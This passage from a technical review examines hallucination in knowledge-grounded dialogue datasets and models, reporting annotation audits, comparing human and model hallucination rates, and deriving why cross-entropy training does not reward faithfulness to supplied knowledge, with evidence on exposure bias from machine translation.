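Differences between the judges probably account for much of the rest. The crowdworkers' form had them check for unsupported content first, and they agreed with each other less than the linguists did. Dziri and colleagues report no comparison of the two groups on the same replies, which would show how much stricter the crowdworkers were.

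The FaithDial estimate comes from a different selection of conversations, all started by the information seeker. But it is not fully independent of the audit: Dziri and colleagues used the same labels for FaithDial, and both papers report the same agreement scores on 500 replies, which suggests that some of the annotation work was shared.

Rashkin and colleagues made an independent count in 2021, before the audit appeared. Their NLI model classed only 23% of the training replies as entailed by the evidence. The other 77% includes generic remarks, which an NLI model also rejects, so it is not a hallucination rate. Adding the generic replies to the linguists' total gives about 67% not entailed. The NLI figure is ten points higher, which is unsurprising because the method often rejects faithful dialogue. The true rate for this corpus therefore probably lies between three-fifths and three-quarters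 under the strict definition.

### What people added

To find out what the unsupported content was, the annotators also classified replies by speech act, using a scheme called Verbal Response Modes that William Stiles published in 1992. The audit used six of its categories:

- Disclosure reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences.
- Edification gives information that is, in principle, objective.
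- Advisement tries to guide the other person's behaviour.
- Confirmation agrees, disagrees or compares experiences.
- A question asks for information or guidance.
- Acknowledgement only shows that the speaker has received the message.

Disclosure was the most common category among hallucinated replies, at 50.9% in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. Unsupported edification was also common, and a reply could belong to both categories. In one conversation about time travel, the passage describes stories in which a traveller changes history. The wizard replies that the best version is in *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, which "breaks zero logical rules". The passage supports neither the preference nor the claim about the plot.

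Some of the content that annotators counted as unsupported is much milder, and a developer worried about misinformation would have little reason to remove it. For example, when a user complained that romance is portrayed as unattainable grand gestures, the wizard agreed and then restated a sentence about love from the passage. The annotators labelled this a partial hallucination because the passage does not support the agreement. The crowdworkers' form also listed repeating information from the other speaker as a type of unsupported content.

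The audit also can't show how many replies were false, because Dziri and colleagues did not check the extra facts that people added, which they describe as "either true or false". The disclosure figure is alarming for a system that must never claim to have a personal life, but the number of wrong facts matters more for one that must not misstate the terms of a loan.

A word count by Rashkin and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much personal talk matters. They found words such as "I" and "my" in 44% of the *Wizard of Wikipedia* training replies. Some of these replies are supported. In one that the audit's annotators accepted, the wizard doesn't know where dragons originated but knows that they appear in the myths of many cultures. Even if every first-person reply were unsupported, a total of 62% unsupported would mean that at least 18 in every 100 replies are unsupported and have no first-person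 wording. A filter that removed only first-person replies would miss these.

### Why the collection instructions invited it

The crowdworkers were mostly doing what the task encouraged. Dinan and colleagues told each wizard to imagine having just met a curious stranger and being eager to discuss a topic with them. They also asked wizards to make the facts fun, and together these requests naturally lead to personal talk. For CMU-DoG, Zhou and colleagues went further and told workers, when both had the document, to imagine that they had just watched the film. A worker who had never seen it would have had to invent the experience.

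Gopalakrishnan and colleagues asked TopicalChat workers for natural and engaging conversations of at least 20 turns. Partners rated the quality of each other's messages as they went, and workers with exceptionally good conversations earned bonuses. It would be hard to talk for that long using only a reading set, and partners are more likely to give a high rating to an interesting remark than to a careful paraphrase.

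The way the corpora record knowledge may also add to the totals. A wizard in *Wizard of Wikipedia* could select only one sentence for each reply. If the reply drew on two, the fact from the other sentence would look unsupported to anyone who saw only the selected one. Nobody has measured how often this happened, but it would raise the count of extra facts, not of personal remarks.

CMU-DoG showed early signs of poor grounding. Zhou and colleagues scored each conversation by its word overlap with the document and rated 1,443 of the 4,112 as low quality for having too little. They still trained their models on all of them. Low overlap does not prove that the document fails to support a conversation, but it was a good reason to read a sample.

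### What models produced after training

The same two linguists labelled 200 test replies from each of three models on each corpus. GPT-2 received the knowledge and the conversation as one continuous text, while DoHA used a separate attention mechanism for each. The control-code model, built on GPT-2 for the audit, was trained with labels describing how closely each training reply kept to its evidence. All three used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6.

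The next table gives the results as percentages of replies. The gap is the model's total minus the human total for the same corpus, in percentage points. The last column is the size of the gap divided by its standard error.

| Corpus | Model | Fully hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Total | Uncooperative | Gap | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 3.6 | +19.2 | 4.4 |
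| Wizard of Wikipedia | DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 7.1 | +6.5 | 1.4 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Control codes | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 | −26.0 | 5.4 |
| CMU-DoG | GPT-2 | 75.5 | 6.0 | 81.5 | 5.5 | +15.0 | 3.5 |
| CMU-DoG | DoHA | 62.5 | 10.0 | 72.5 | 5.0 | +6.0 | 1.3 |
| CMU-DoG | Control codes | 62.5 | 4.5 | 67.0 | 17.0 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| TopicalChat | GPT-2 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 79.0 | 5.0 | +15.1 | 3.4 |
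| TopicalChat | DoHA | 53.0 | 25.0 | 78.0 | 5.0 | +14.1 | 3.1 |
| TopicalChat | Control codes | 48.5 | 16.7 | 65.2 | 20.7 | +1.3 | 0.3 |

In Dziri and colleagues' table, GPT-2's overall hallucination rate on *Wizard of Wikipedia* is 19.2 points higher than the human wizards' rate, though their text describes this as an increase in full hallucination. Full hallucination rose by 46.3 points, from 19.7% in the human replies to 66.0% in GPT-2's, while partial hallucination fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. The kind of hallucination therefore changed even more than the amount. Unlike the human wizards' hallucinated replies, GPT-2's usually included nothing from the passage.

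In one example, a user asks what the other speaker thinks about cinematography, and the knowledge provided is a long definition of it. In GPT-2's reply, the speaker is studying the subject and has practised photography for over 15 years. In DoHA's reply, the speaker enjoys the science and art of motion-picture photography, which combines an invented feeling with a phrase from the passage. The control-code model's reply consists of "You're right", a copy of the definition and "What about you?"

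Copying of this kind explains much of the control-code model's low hallucination rate. On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, 42.0% of its replies were supported but uncooperative, and most uncooperative replies repeated large parts of the evidence without adapting them to the conversation. Another 19.5% of its replies were both faithful and cooperative, compared with 11.7% for GPT-2 and 12.7% for DoHA. The linguists found a higher share, 24.1%, among human replies, even though the model hallucinated less than people did.

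### Whether models amplify hallucination

With 200 replies in each group, the standard error of the gap between a human share $p_h$ and a model share $p_m$ is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{200} + \frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{200}}$$

For GPT-2 on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, the standard error is about 4.4 points, so a gap of 19.2 is very unlikely to be chance. DoHA's gap of 6.5 points on the same corpus is 1.4 standard errors and could well be chance. GPT-2 shows a clear increase on all three corpora, as does DoHA on TopicalChat. The control-code model shows a clear decrease on *Wizard of Wikipedia*. The other four of the nine gaps are too small to interpret.

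The calculation assumes that the two samples are otherwise comparable, but the human replies came from the training conversations and the model replies from the test conversations, so people and models were not answering the same users. The result also depends on the choice of human baseline. Against the crowdworkers' 74.4%, GPT-2's gap would shrink to 6.8 points and DoHA would hallucinate less than people. The linguists' baseline is still fairer because the same two linguists judged the models.

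A larger set of labels supports the view that models amplify the unfaithfulness in their training data. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, annotators judged 70% of all model replies unattributable, but only 30.8% of those from the control-code model. The four models contributed roughly equal numbers of replies, so the other three (GPT-2, DoHA and T5) must have averaged about 83%. The linguists' average for human replies across the same three corpora was 64%. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their early TopicalChat models. Raters judged how well replies used the selected sentence, on a scale from 0 to 3. Human replies scored 1.92, and the two models that received the sentence scored 0.63 and 0.80. This comparison favoured people, because the researchers had selected each sentence for its similarity to the human reply.

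Other results point the opposite way. On test conversations about familiar topics, the NLI model that classed 23% of the training replies as entailed did the same for 34.2% of replies from Rashkin and colleagues' plain GPT-2 and 45.1% from their plain T5. Rashkin and colleagues used the same nucleus threshold as the audit. Their models did use the first person slightly more than people did, in about 49% of replies. The models also copied more, with a lexical precision of 0.56 for GPT-2 and 0.64 for T5, compared with 0.43 in the training replies. An NLI model that readily accepts copied wording could therefore overrate their replies.

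Human ratings of T5 are harder to dismiss. When Dziri and colleagues trained T5 on *Wizard of Wikipedia* for their FaithDial experiments, raters found hallucination in 48.0% of its replies to that corpus's test conversations, lower than every estimate for the human replies. The rates for the versions trained on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat were 68.4% and 71.4%, slightly above the linguists' figures for human replies, though the differences could be due to chance. It is unclear why T5 did so much better here than in BEGIN, but the BEGIN version was given only the previous turn of the conversation and, for *Wizard of Wikipedia*, was tested only on topics absent from training.

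The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the audit's abstract. Models trained on these conversations hallucinated at a high rate, and GPT-2 clearly exceeded the human rate when people judged its replies. But T5 sometimes fell below the human rate, so training on such data does not always amplify hallucination. The audit did not test what caused the increases, although it suggests several explanations, including exposure bias. It also covered only English corpora, small models and a single decoding setting, and its strict definition counted harmless opinions as hallucinations in both models' and people's replies.

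### Audits of newer data and models

*Listen to the Context* (2025) applies a similar audit to instruction-tuning data, the example requests and answers that teach a language model to do what users ask. After finding that ClimateGPT, a model for questions about climate, was less faithful than the general-purpose Llama 2 Chat, it examines the data used to tune ClimateGPT. The supplied context supported 93% of the claims in reference answers from the "senior expert" part of the grounded data, but only 52% in the "expert" part and 43% in the open-ended "non-expert" part. In a separate set of closed-ended questions, where the prompt contained the context, the figure was 90%.

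These percentages are for individual claims, so they look better than percentages for whole replies would. If an answer makes three claims and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the answer has about a 27% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The spread still shows that datasets newer than the crowdsourced conversations of 2018 and 2019 also contain unsupported references. When the researchers left the closed-ended examples out of the training data, the share of supported claims in the model's answers fell to 49%, although those examples had not come from a retrieval system.

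Larger models that receive the knowledge in a prompt seem to do much better than the fine-tuned models of 2022. *HalluDial* (2024) used an automatic judge on replies from several large language models and found them generally of fairly high quality when the supplied knowledge was accurate and appropriate. The single-digit rates that Cho and colleagues found on financial questions are consistent with this. These figures are not directly comparable with the linguists' 81.2% for GPT-2, because the tasks, judges and definitions differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

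The low rates may somewhat understate how often models are unfaithful when the test conversations are machine-written, as in the financial benchmark. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark for multi-turn systems that retrieve documents, compares models on human and synthetic conversations. All the models scored higher on the synthetic ones on each of two faithfulness measures.

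## What minimising cross-entropy rewards, and why grounding is not part of it

Cross-entropy training allows unsupported replies largely because its formula depends only on how much probability the model gives to the words a person wrote. The knowledge helps the model predict those words, but the formula has no term that compares the reply with the knowledge. Several consequences can be derived from the formula without an experiment.

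### Derivation: the best possible model copies the corpus

Let $p(y \mid x, k)$ be the probability that a crowdworker who sees history $x$ and knowledge $k$ writes reply $y$, and let $q(y \mid x, k)$ be the probability the model gives to the same reply. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ splits the expected loss on a whole reply into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log q] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log p]}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

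The first part is the entropy of the human replies, which measures how unpredictable they are. Training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the model's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every reply the same probability that people do. If 62% of human replies are unsupported, as the linguists found for *Wizard of Wikipedia*, the model with the lowest loss puts 62% of its probability on unsupported replies. Sampling from its full distribution would produce unsupported replies at that rate, though other decoding methods could raise or lower the rate.

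### Derivation: what a faithful model pays

Let $U$ be the set of unsupported replies. A model that gives $U$ a different share of probability from the one people give it must pay at least

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \;\geq\; p(U)\log\frac{p(U)}{q(U)} + \bigl(1-p(U)\bigr)\log\frac{1-p(U)}{1-q(U)}$$

The two sides are equal when the model matches people perfectly in every other respect. With $p(U) = 0.62$ and $q(U) = 0.01$, the right-hand side is $0.62 \ln 62 + 0.38 \ln(0.38/0.99)$, or about 2.2 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Over a 20-token reply, that is 0.11 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 12%. A developer who chose between models by perplexity on held-out conversations would reject the faithful one.

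The same formula gives the cost of other shares.

| Probability the model gives to unsupported replies | Extra loss per reply (nats) | Extra loss per token, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.20 | 0.110 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| 30% | 0.22 | 0.011 |
| 62% | 0 | 0 |
| 81.2% | 0.10 | 0.005 |

These figures hold only if workers are equally likely to write something unsupported in every conversation. In practice, they are more likely to do so when asked "Do you surf?" than when asked about the history of surfing. This variation increases the extra loss a model incurs by being faithful. If the context fully determined whether a worker would add something unsupported, a model that gave unsupported replies a probability of 1% in every context would incur about 2.9 nats of extra loss per reply.

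The last row treats the share of GPT-2's *Wizard of Wikipedia* replies that the linguists labelled hallucinated as if it were the model's own probability of hallucinating. The loss does penalise a model for exceeding the human rate, but the penalty at 81.2% is less than a twentieth of the penalty for near-perfect faithfulness.

### Derivation: how little one correct fact weighs

Suppose that a 20-token reply contains a year stated in the passage, and that the model gives the correct year a probability of 0.5. Raising this to 0.9 cuts the chance of sampling something else from one in two to one in ten. The mean loss falls by only

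$$\frac{1}{20}\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.03 \text{ nats}$$

The formula gives a year the same weight as a comma, so the model could gain just as much by raising the probability of each of the other 19 tokens by about 3%, for example from 0.50 to 0.516. It could easily do that by learning how crowdworkers usually phrase their enthusiasm.

The loss also does not depend on how the model distributes the remaining probability. If the reference describes a wave carrying the surfer towards the "shore" and the model gives that word 0.6, the loss at that position is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to "beach", which is a harmless paraphrase, or to "horizon", which reverses the direction.

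In *Generating Dialogue Responses from a Semantic Latent Space*, Ko, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain bland chatbot replies with a similar observation. They argue that a model trained with cross-entropy cannot pool the probability of replies that mean similar things. If 90% of the probability is spread evenly over 100 specific replies, each has only 0.9%, so a stock phrase with 5% is the most probable single reply. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their experiments used ordinary chat without grounding knowledge.

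A stock phrase can also be unfaithful. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a dataset of conversations based on public-service documents. A user has let their car insurance lapse while on active military duty. The document explains how to avoid a penalty and which papers to provide, but the model, when decoded for likelihood alone, replies that it found no relevant information. That reply appears in around 1,800 of the 24,603 training samples.

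Cross-entropy already scores whole replies, because the token losses add up to the negative log-probability of the complete reply. It scores them by how likely a person was to write them, so it does not distinguish a supported reply from an unsupported one that is equally common. Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024), in *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models*, are therefore only partly right to blame the word-level form of the loss and argue that factual consistency needs signals about meaning and whole sequences.

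### Derivation: how much the loss can reward using the knowledge

Without the knowledge, the lowest loss any model can reach is the entropy of the replies given the history, $H(Y \mid X)$. With the knowledge, it is $H(Y \mid X, K)$. The difference is the most that the loss can reward a model for using the knowledge, and it is called the conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y; K \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, K)$$

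*A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models* (Cukier, 2026) uses this identity to study how the phrases on either side of a query word depend on each other. Conditional mutual information is zero when two variables are independent given the third. In grounded dialogue, that would mean workers wrote the same things whatever passage they saw. A model that ignored the passage could then reach the lowest possible loss.

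The reward for using the passage also falls sharply when workers ignore it in some of their replies. Suppose that a passage gives one of ten equally likely years, and the conversation offers no hint. If workers always repeat the passage's year, knowing the passage lowers the best achievable cross-entropy at that token by $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. If they repeat it in 38% of replies and otherwise pick one of the ten years at random, the reduction is only 0.39 nats. The model that minimises cross-entropy then gives the passage's year a probability of 0.44, so more than half of its sampled replies contain a year that the passage does not support.

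Published perplexities give a rough estimate of how much knowledge can lower cross-entropy on *Wizard of Wikipedia*. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) reports that BART-Large had a perplexity of 14.7 without knowledge and 7.9 when given the sentence the wizard had selected. The difference in cross-entropy is the logarithm of the ratio, 0.62 nats per token, or about 12 nats over 20 tokens. This estimate could be too high or too low because neither model reaches its minimum cross-entropy.

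This reward is more than five times the 2.2-nat penalty for faithfulness. At least on this corpus, then, cross-entropy does reward a model for using the passage. BART-Large clearly used the selected sentence when given it, since the word overlap (F1) between its replies and that sentence rose from 17.4 to 61.2.

But using the knowledge is different from staying within it. Nandwani and colleagues measure how much a document $d$ contributes to a reply $r$, given the history $h$, with the pointwise version of the same quantity:

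$$\log \frac{P(r \mid d, h)}{P(r \mid h)}$$

*Human-like informative conversations* (2021) also uses a pointwise measure of this kind, to separate what new facts add to a reply from what the conversation adds. Its average over human replies, computed with the true probabilities, is $I(Y; K \mid X)$. The measure is also a sum of one term per token, so it shows which tokens the reward comes from. In the surfing reply, the passage makes "forward face of a moving wave" far more predictable, but it should make "I absolutely love to" only slightly more predictable. A model can therefore get most of the reward by copying the phrase about the wave, even if it also invents a hobby.

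Even a loss term for knowledge may not keep replies grounded. In one of their models, Dinan and colleagues added a second cross-entropy term that rewards the model for selecting the same knowledge sentence as the wizard. This term improves the selection but does not measure whether the reply goes beyond the selected sentence.

### Why log loss is sensitive to bad references

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, argue that log loss, their name for cross-entropy, magnifies the influence of bad references. The loss on a single example has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the model gives the reference zero probability, however good its other predictions are. The model therefore has to give some probability to everything people might write, including bad replies.

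When the model gives a reference token probability $q$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score (before scores are converted to probabilities) has magnitude $1-q$. The larger this magnitude, the more strongly training pushes the score up. It is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, but only 0.1 for one with probability 0.9. An invented detail in the reference reply is usually hard to predict from the passage, so its score tends to be among those pushed up most strongly.

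Kang and Hashimoto illustrate the problem by fitting a single Gaussian to data from two separate groups. The larger group, centred on zero, represents valid references, and the smaller one, off to the right, represents invalid references. Minimising log loss produces a curve that spans both groups and peaks at around 3, where there is hardly any data. This happens because log loss is lowest when the curve is centred on the average of all the data. If one point in five lay at 15 and the rest at zero, the centre would be 3. Choosing the most probable output doesn't help, because the curve peaks away from the valid references.

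They compare log loss with total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. It cannot exceed 1, so a few strange references have limited influence, and the curve fitted this way stays near the larger group. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q)^2 \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

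A low enough KL divergence thus guarantees that the model's replies resemble people's. Since unsupported replies are one possible set of outputs, the model's rate of unsupported replies must also be close to the human rate. But guaranteeing that the two rates are within 10 percentage points of each other requires a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats for the whole reply, or 0.001 nats per token over 20 tokens, which changes perplexity by only about 0.1%.

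To see how common bad references are, Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news text used to train summarisers. They found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model receives. In one example, the text reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and the headline adds the day, Thursday. A trained model's average loss was 34.3 on headlines that needed new facts and 20.5 on headlines that the text entailed. By these figures, the 35% of headlines with new facts account for about 47% of the total loss.

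Over 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 needed new facts. The losses appear to be totals per headline, so length may explain part of the gap. Still, *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts* (2024) also reports that models' probabilities differ between hallucinated and entailed text. Kang and Hashimoto respond by leaving the highest-loss examples out of training.

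Their argument works best when bad references are a minority. If 62% of the references are unsupported, a perfectly faithful model has a total variation distance of at least 0.62 from the human replies, while a model that imitates them exactly has a distance of zero. For a model flexible enough to imitate the whole corpus, total variation therefore has the same optimum as log loss. A robust loss can limit the damage from unusual examples, but it does not make grounding part of the objective.

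### Why calibrated models make errors even with clean data

A different line of argument does not rely on bad references at all. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, assume that every training document is true and contains at most one fact. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. They also assume that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that none of the unseen statements is much more likely to be true than the others. With probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

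$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by $n$. This ratio estimates how often a new document would contain a fact absent from training. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives probability $p$ have an average probability of $p$ in real text. Such a model must reserve roughly the right amount of probability for unseen facts, but it cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, so almost all of that probability falls on false ones.

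Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". They compare generating a valid response with the simpler task of classifying responses as valid or erroneous. Their test set is half valid training responses and half errors drawn at random. A response counts as valid if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible errors and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid responses. Without prompts, the result is

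$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of generated responses that are errors, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts many errors, each of them has more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's probability, so the model must generate errors often. If it rejects many valid responses, calibration requires the model to put a similar amount of probability below the threshold. Valid responses below the threshold can have at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ in total, so errors must have the rest. For arbitrary facts, the theorem again gives a minimum error rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If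 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model (one that has had only this initial training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Cross-entropy matters here because it keeps $\delta$ small. Let $A$ be the set of responses above the threshold. Multiply the model's probability for each of them by a factor $s$, and rescale everything to sum to 1. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $s$, at $s = 1$, is

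$$q(A) - p(A)$$

If this is not zero, a small adjustment in one direction lowers the loss. Training should therefore bring the two probabilities close together, provided the model can make that adjustment.

The same algebra works for any set of replies that the model can distinguish from other replies, including the unsupported set $U$. If a model assigns 1% probability to unsupported replies when people write them 62% of the time, the derivative is −0.61, so raising their probability lowers the loss. Further training on the same corpus would therefore push a faithful model back towards hallucination.

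The theorems imply much less about grounded replies. When a passage contains the answer, anyone with the passage can check whether a reply is supported. Kalai and Vempala see "no clear statistical argument" that hallucination relative to a supplied source must occur, since a system could filter out replies that fail this check. In the terms of the 2025 result, a model that reads the passage accurately can have a classification error close to zero, which makes the lower bound uninformative.

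The theorem on arbitrary facts requires correct answers to be random and independent across prompts, and a passage that states the answer breaks that requirement. It would therefore be misleading to conclude that nearly every grounded reply should be wrong just because almost every combination of a conversation and a passage appears only once in training.

Two parts of the argument still apply. If the user asks something the passage does not cover, such as where the speaker surfs, the model must either answer from memory or abstain. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model will make errors if it is too limited to separate valid from invalid responses. Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It must treat "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, so it completes them with the wrong pronoun at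 least half the time. A generator that cannot follow a long passage has a similar problem.

The bounds also concern models as they are after cross-entropy training, before any further training. Kalai and colleagues note that a system which answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated. Later training with other objectives can also make a model less calibrated.

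### Whether the data alone are at fault

A statistician might object that the fault lies with the training data rather than with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. On this view, a model that learns to write unsupported replies has correctly learned what people do, and the remedy is better data.

The objection is right that if every reference were supported, the best possible model would never write an unsupported reply, even with the same loss. Zhu and colleagues' results on summarising conversations fit this well. They fine-tuned three models with cross-entropy and scored the output with AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency from 0 to 1.

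| | SAMSum | DialogSum |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference summaries | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Models trained on the human references | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Summaries written by ChatGPT | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Models trained on both kinds of summary | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.90 to 0.93 |

In each case, the models scored about as well as the text they learned from. Adding ChatGPT's summaries raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.13. Adding a loss term that separates the model's internal representations of consistent and inconsistent summaries raised them by a further 0 to 0.04. The scores for ChatGPT come from a sample of 200 summaries, and a summary has less room for personal remarks than a chat reply. Even so, these results are good evidence that the references can matter more than the form of the loss.

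The objection is less convincing as a defence of the loss for this task. As a proper scoring rule, cross-entropy rewards accurate prediction of what a crowdworker would write next, but a developer wants to know what a system can say based on the passage. The two match only if the crowdworkers wrote only what the passage supported, which the instructions for these three corpora did not ask them to do.

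Training on clean data would also reward faithfulness only weakly. If every reference reply is supported, a model that gives unsupported replies a total probability of $q(U)$ raises its expected loss by at least $-\ln(1 - q(U))$. At 5%, this minimum is about 0.05 nats per reply, or less than 0.003 per token for a 20-token reply. Training a limited model on limited data could easily leave an error of this size, which would barely change the held-out loss. Yet one unsupported reply in 20 may be far too many for someone relying on the system.

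The wizards' own hallucination rate cannot by itself explain why GPT-2 hallucinates more often than they do. The loss penalises this excess, if only slightly, so a perfect fit to the corpus would have removed it. Something else must push the model's replies further from the knowledge, and exposure bias is one candidate.

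## Why models drift further from the knowledge than their training data does

GPT-2 hallucinated more often than the wizards whose replies it learned from, so either it had learned the wrong probabilities or the decoding method distorted them. A small model may also be poor at reading the passage. Researchers have attributed hallucination to the decoding method, to exposure bias, and to parametric knowledge, which is what a pretrained model has already stored in its weights.

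### How one wrong token can lead to others

Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each token. The chance that a 20-token reply contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

This figure accounts only for length and assumes that an error has no effect on the tokens after it. Exposure bias may make further errors more likely, because after a mistake the model has to continue a prefix unlike the human-written ones it learned from.

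If the error rate per token rises from 1% to 10% after the first mistake, the expected number of errors in 20 tokens rises from 0.20 to 0.36. The chance of at least one error stays at 18%, because the first error always follows an error-free prefix. In this simple calculation, exposure bias adds errors to replies that already contain one but doesn't increase the number of replies with errors. GPT-2's replies on *Wizard of Wikipedia* partly fit this pattern, since full hallucination rose much more than total hallucination. But the total also rose, which the calculation can't explain unless supported but unusual wording also makes later predictions less accurate.

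Exposure bias covers only the extra errors that come from unfamiliar prefixes, so it does not explain every chain of inventions. Unsupported openings are very familiar to a model trained on these corpora. After "I've been surfing for", for example, a person would add a number of years, though no passage supplies one, and a model that does the same has imitated people correctly.

Exposure bias also arises only if the model already makes some other error. If a model perfectly matched how people continue every human-written prefix, its own prefixes would have the same distribution as theirs, and there would be no mismatch between training and use.

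### Evidence from translation

The best evidence linking exposure bias to hallucination comes from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, compared cross-entropy with minimum risk training, which scores translations that the model itself produces. The loss is

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \; \sum_{\tilde{y} \in \mathcal{S}(x)} \tilde{P}(\tilde{y} \mid x; \theta)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

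Here $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is a set of translations sampled from the model, four in these experiments, and $\tilde{P}$ is the model's probability for each, rescaled to sum to 1 over the set. The penalty $\Delta$ is 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score against the human translation. Training therefore shifts probability towards the samples that most resemble the human translation.

Wang and Sennrich trained German-to-English models on medical text with cross-entropy, then fine-tuned them with minimum risk training. They tested the models on medical text and on four unfamiliar domains: computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Two German speakers judged the output, counting a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", and turned a line about not listening to deniers into "Do not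 drive or use machines".

The table gives the percentage of hallucinated translations. Label smoothing is a variant of cross-entropy that assigns a little probability to tokens other than the reference token.

| Training | Medical text | Other domains, beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2 | 28 | 35 | 37 |
| Then minimum risk | not reported | 24 | 29 | 33 |
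| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 1 | 27 | 33 | 39 |
| Then minimum risk | not reported | 24 | 26 | 32 |

Minimum risk training removed between 11% and 21% of the hallucinations, depending on the setting. Changing the domain had a far larger effect than changing the loss. Minimum risk training both uses the model's own prefixes and scores whole translations, so some of the reduction in hallucinations may come from the scoring.

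A second analysis shows how an error could persist. Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that the cross-entropy model gave to each token of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the model gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two received similar probabilities, so once a translation had begun wrongly, being unrelated to the source lowered its probability almost no further. This would also explain why larger beams made things worse, since they keep more unlikely openings until the later tokens make up for them. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two probabilities.

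Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured directly how much a model relies on the source. Their method traces the score of each predicted token back through the network and divides the credit among the input tokens. At step $t$, the shares satisfy

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

In an English-to-French model, the source's share fell as the translation got longer. When Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix with part of an unrelated French sentence, even a single token, the source's share dropped sharply. Minimum risk training reduced this drop.

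They also tried word dropout, which replaces 10% of the tokens with random ones during training. This is a cleaner test of exposure bias because the model still learns to predict the human translation token by token. The model relied more on the source after training with corrupted prefixes, but not after training with corrupted sources. Corrupting the source also made the model rely on it less when given unrelated prefixes.

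These measurements also count against a simple account of exposure bias. The model relied on the source more when continuing its own translations than when continuing human ones. Voita and colleagues suggest that machine translations are simpler and so easier to continue. The danger seems to come from prefixes that are already unrelated to the source, not from model-written prefixes in general. However, relying more on the source doesn't guarantee a correct translation, and this study did not count hallucinations.

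### Whether errors accumulate in open-ended text

Studies of open-ended text disagree about the size of the problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, 2019) trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either human-written prefixes or its own. They divided the quality or diversity score of the continuations from human prefixes by the score of those from the model's prefixes, so a ratio above 1 means that human prefixes help.

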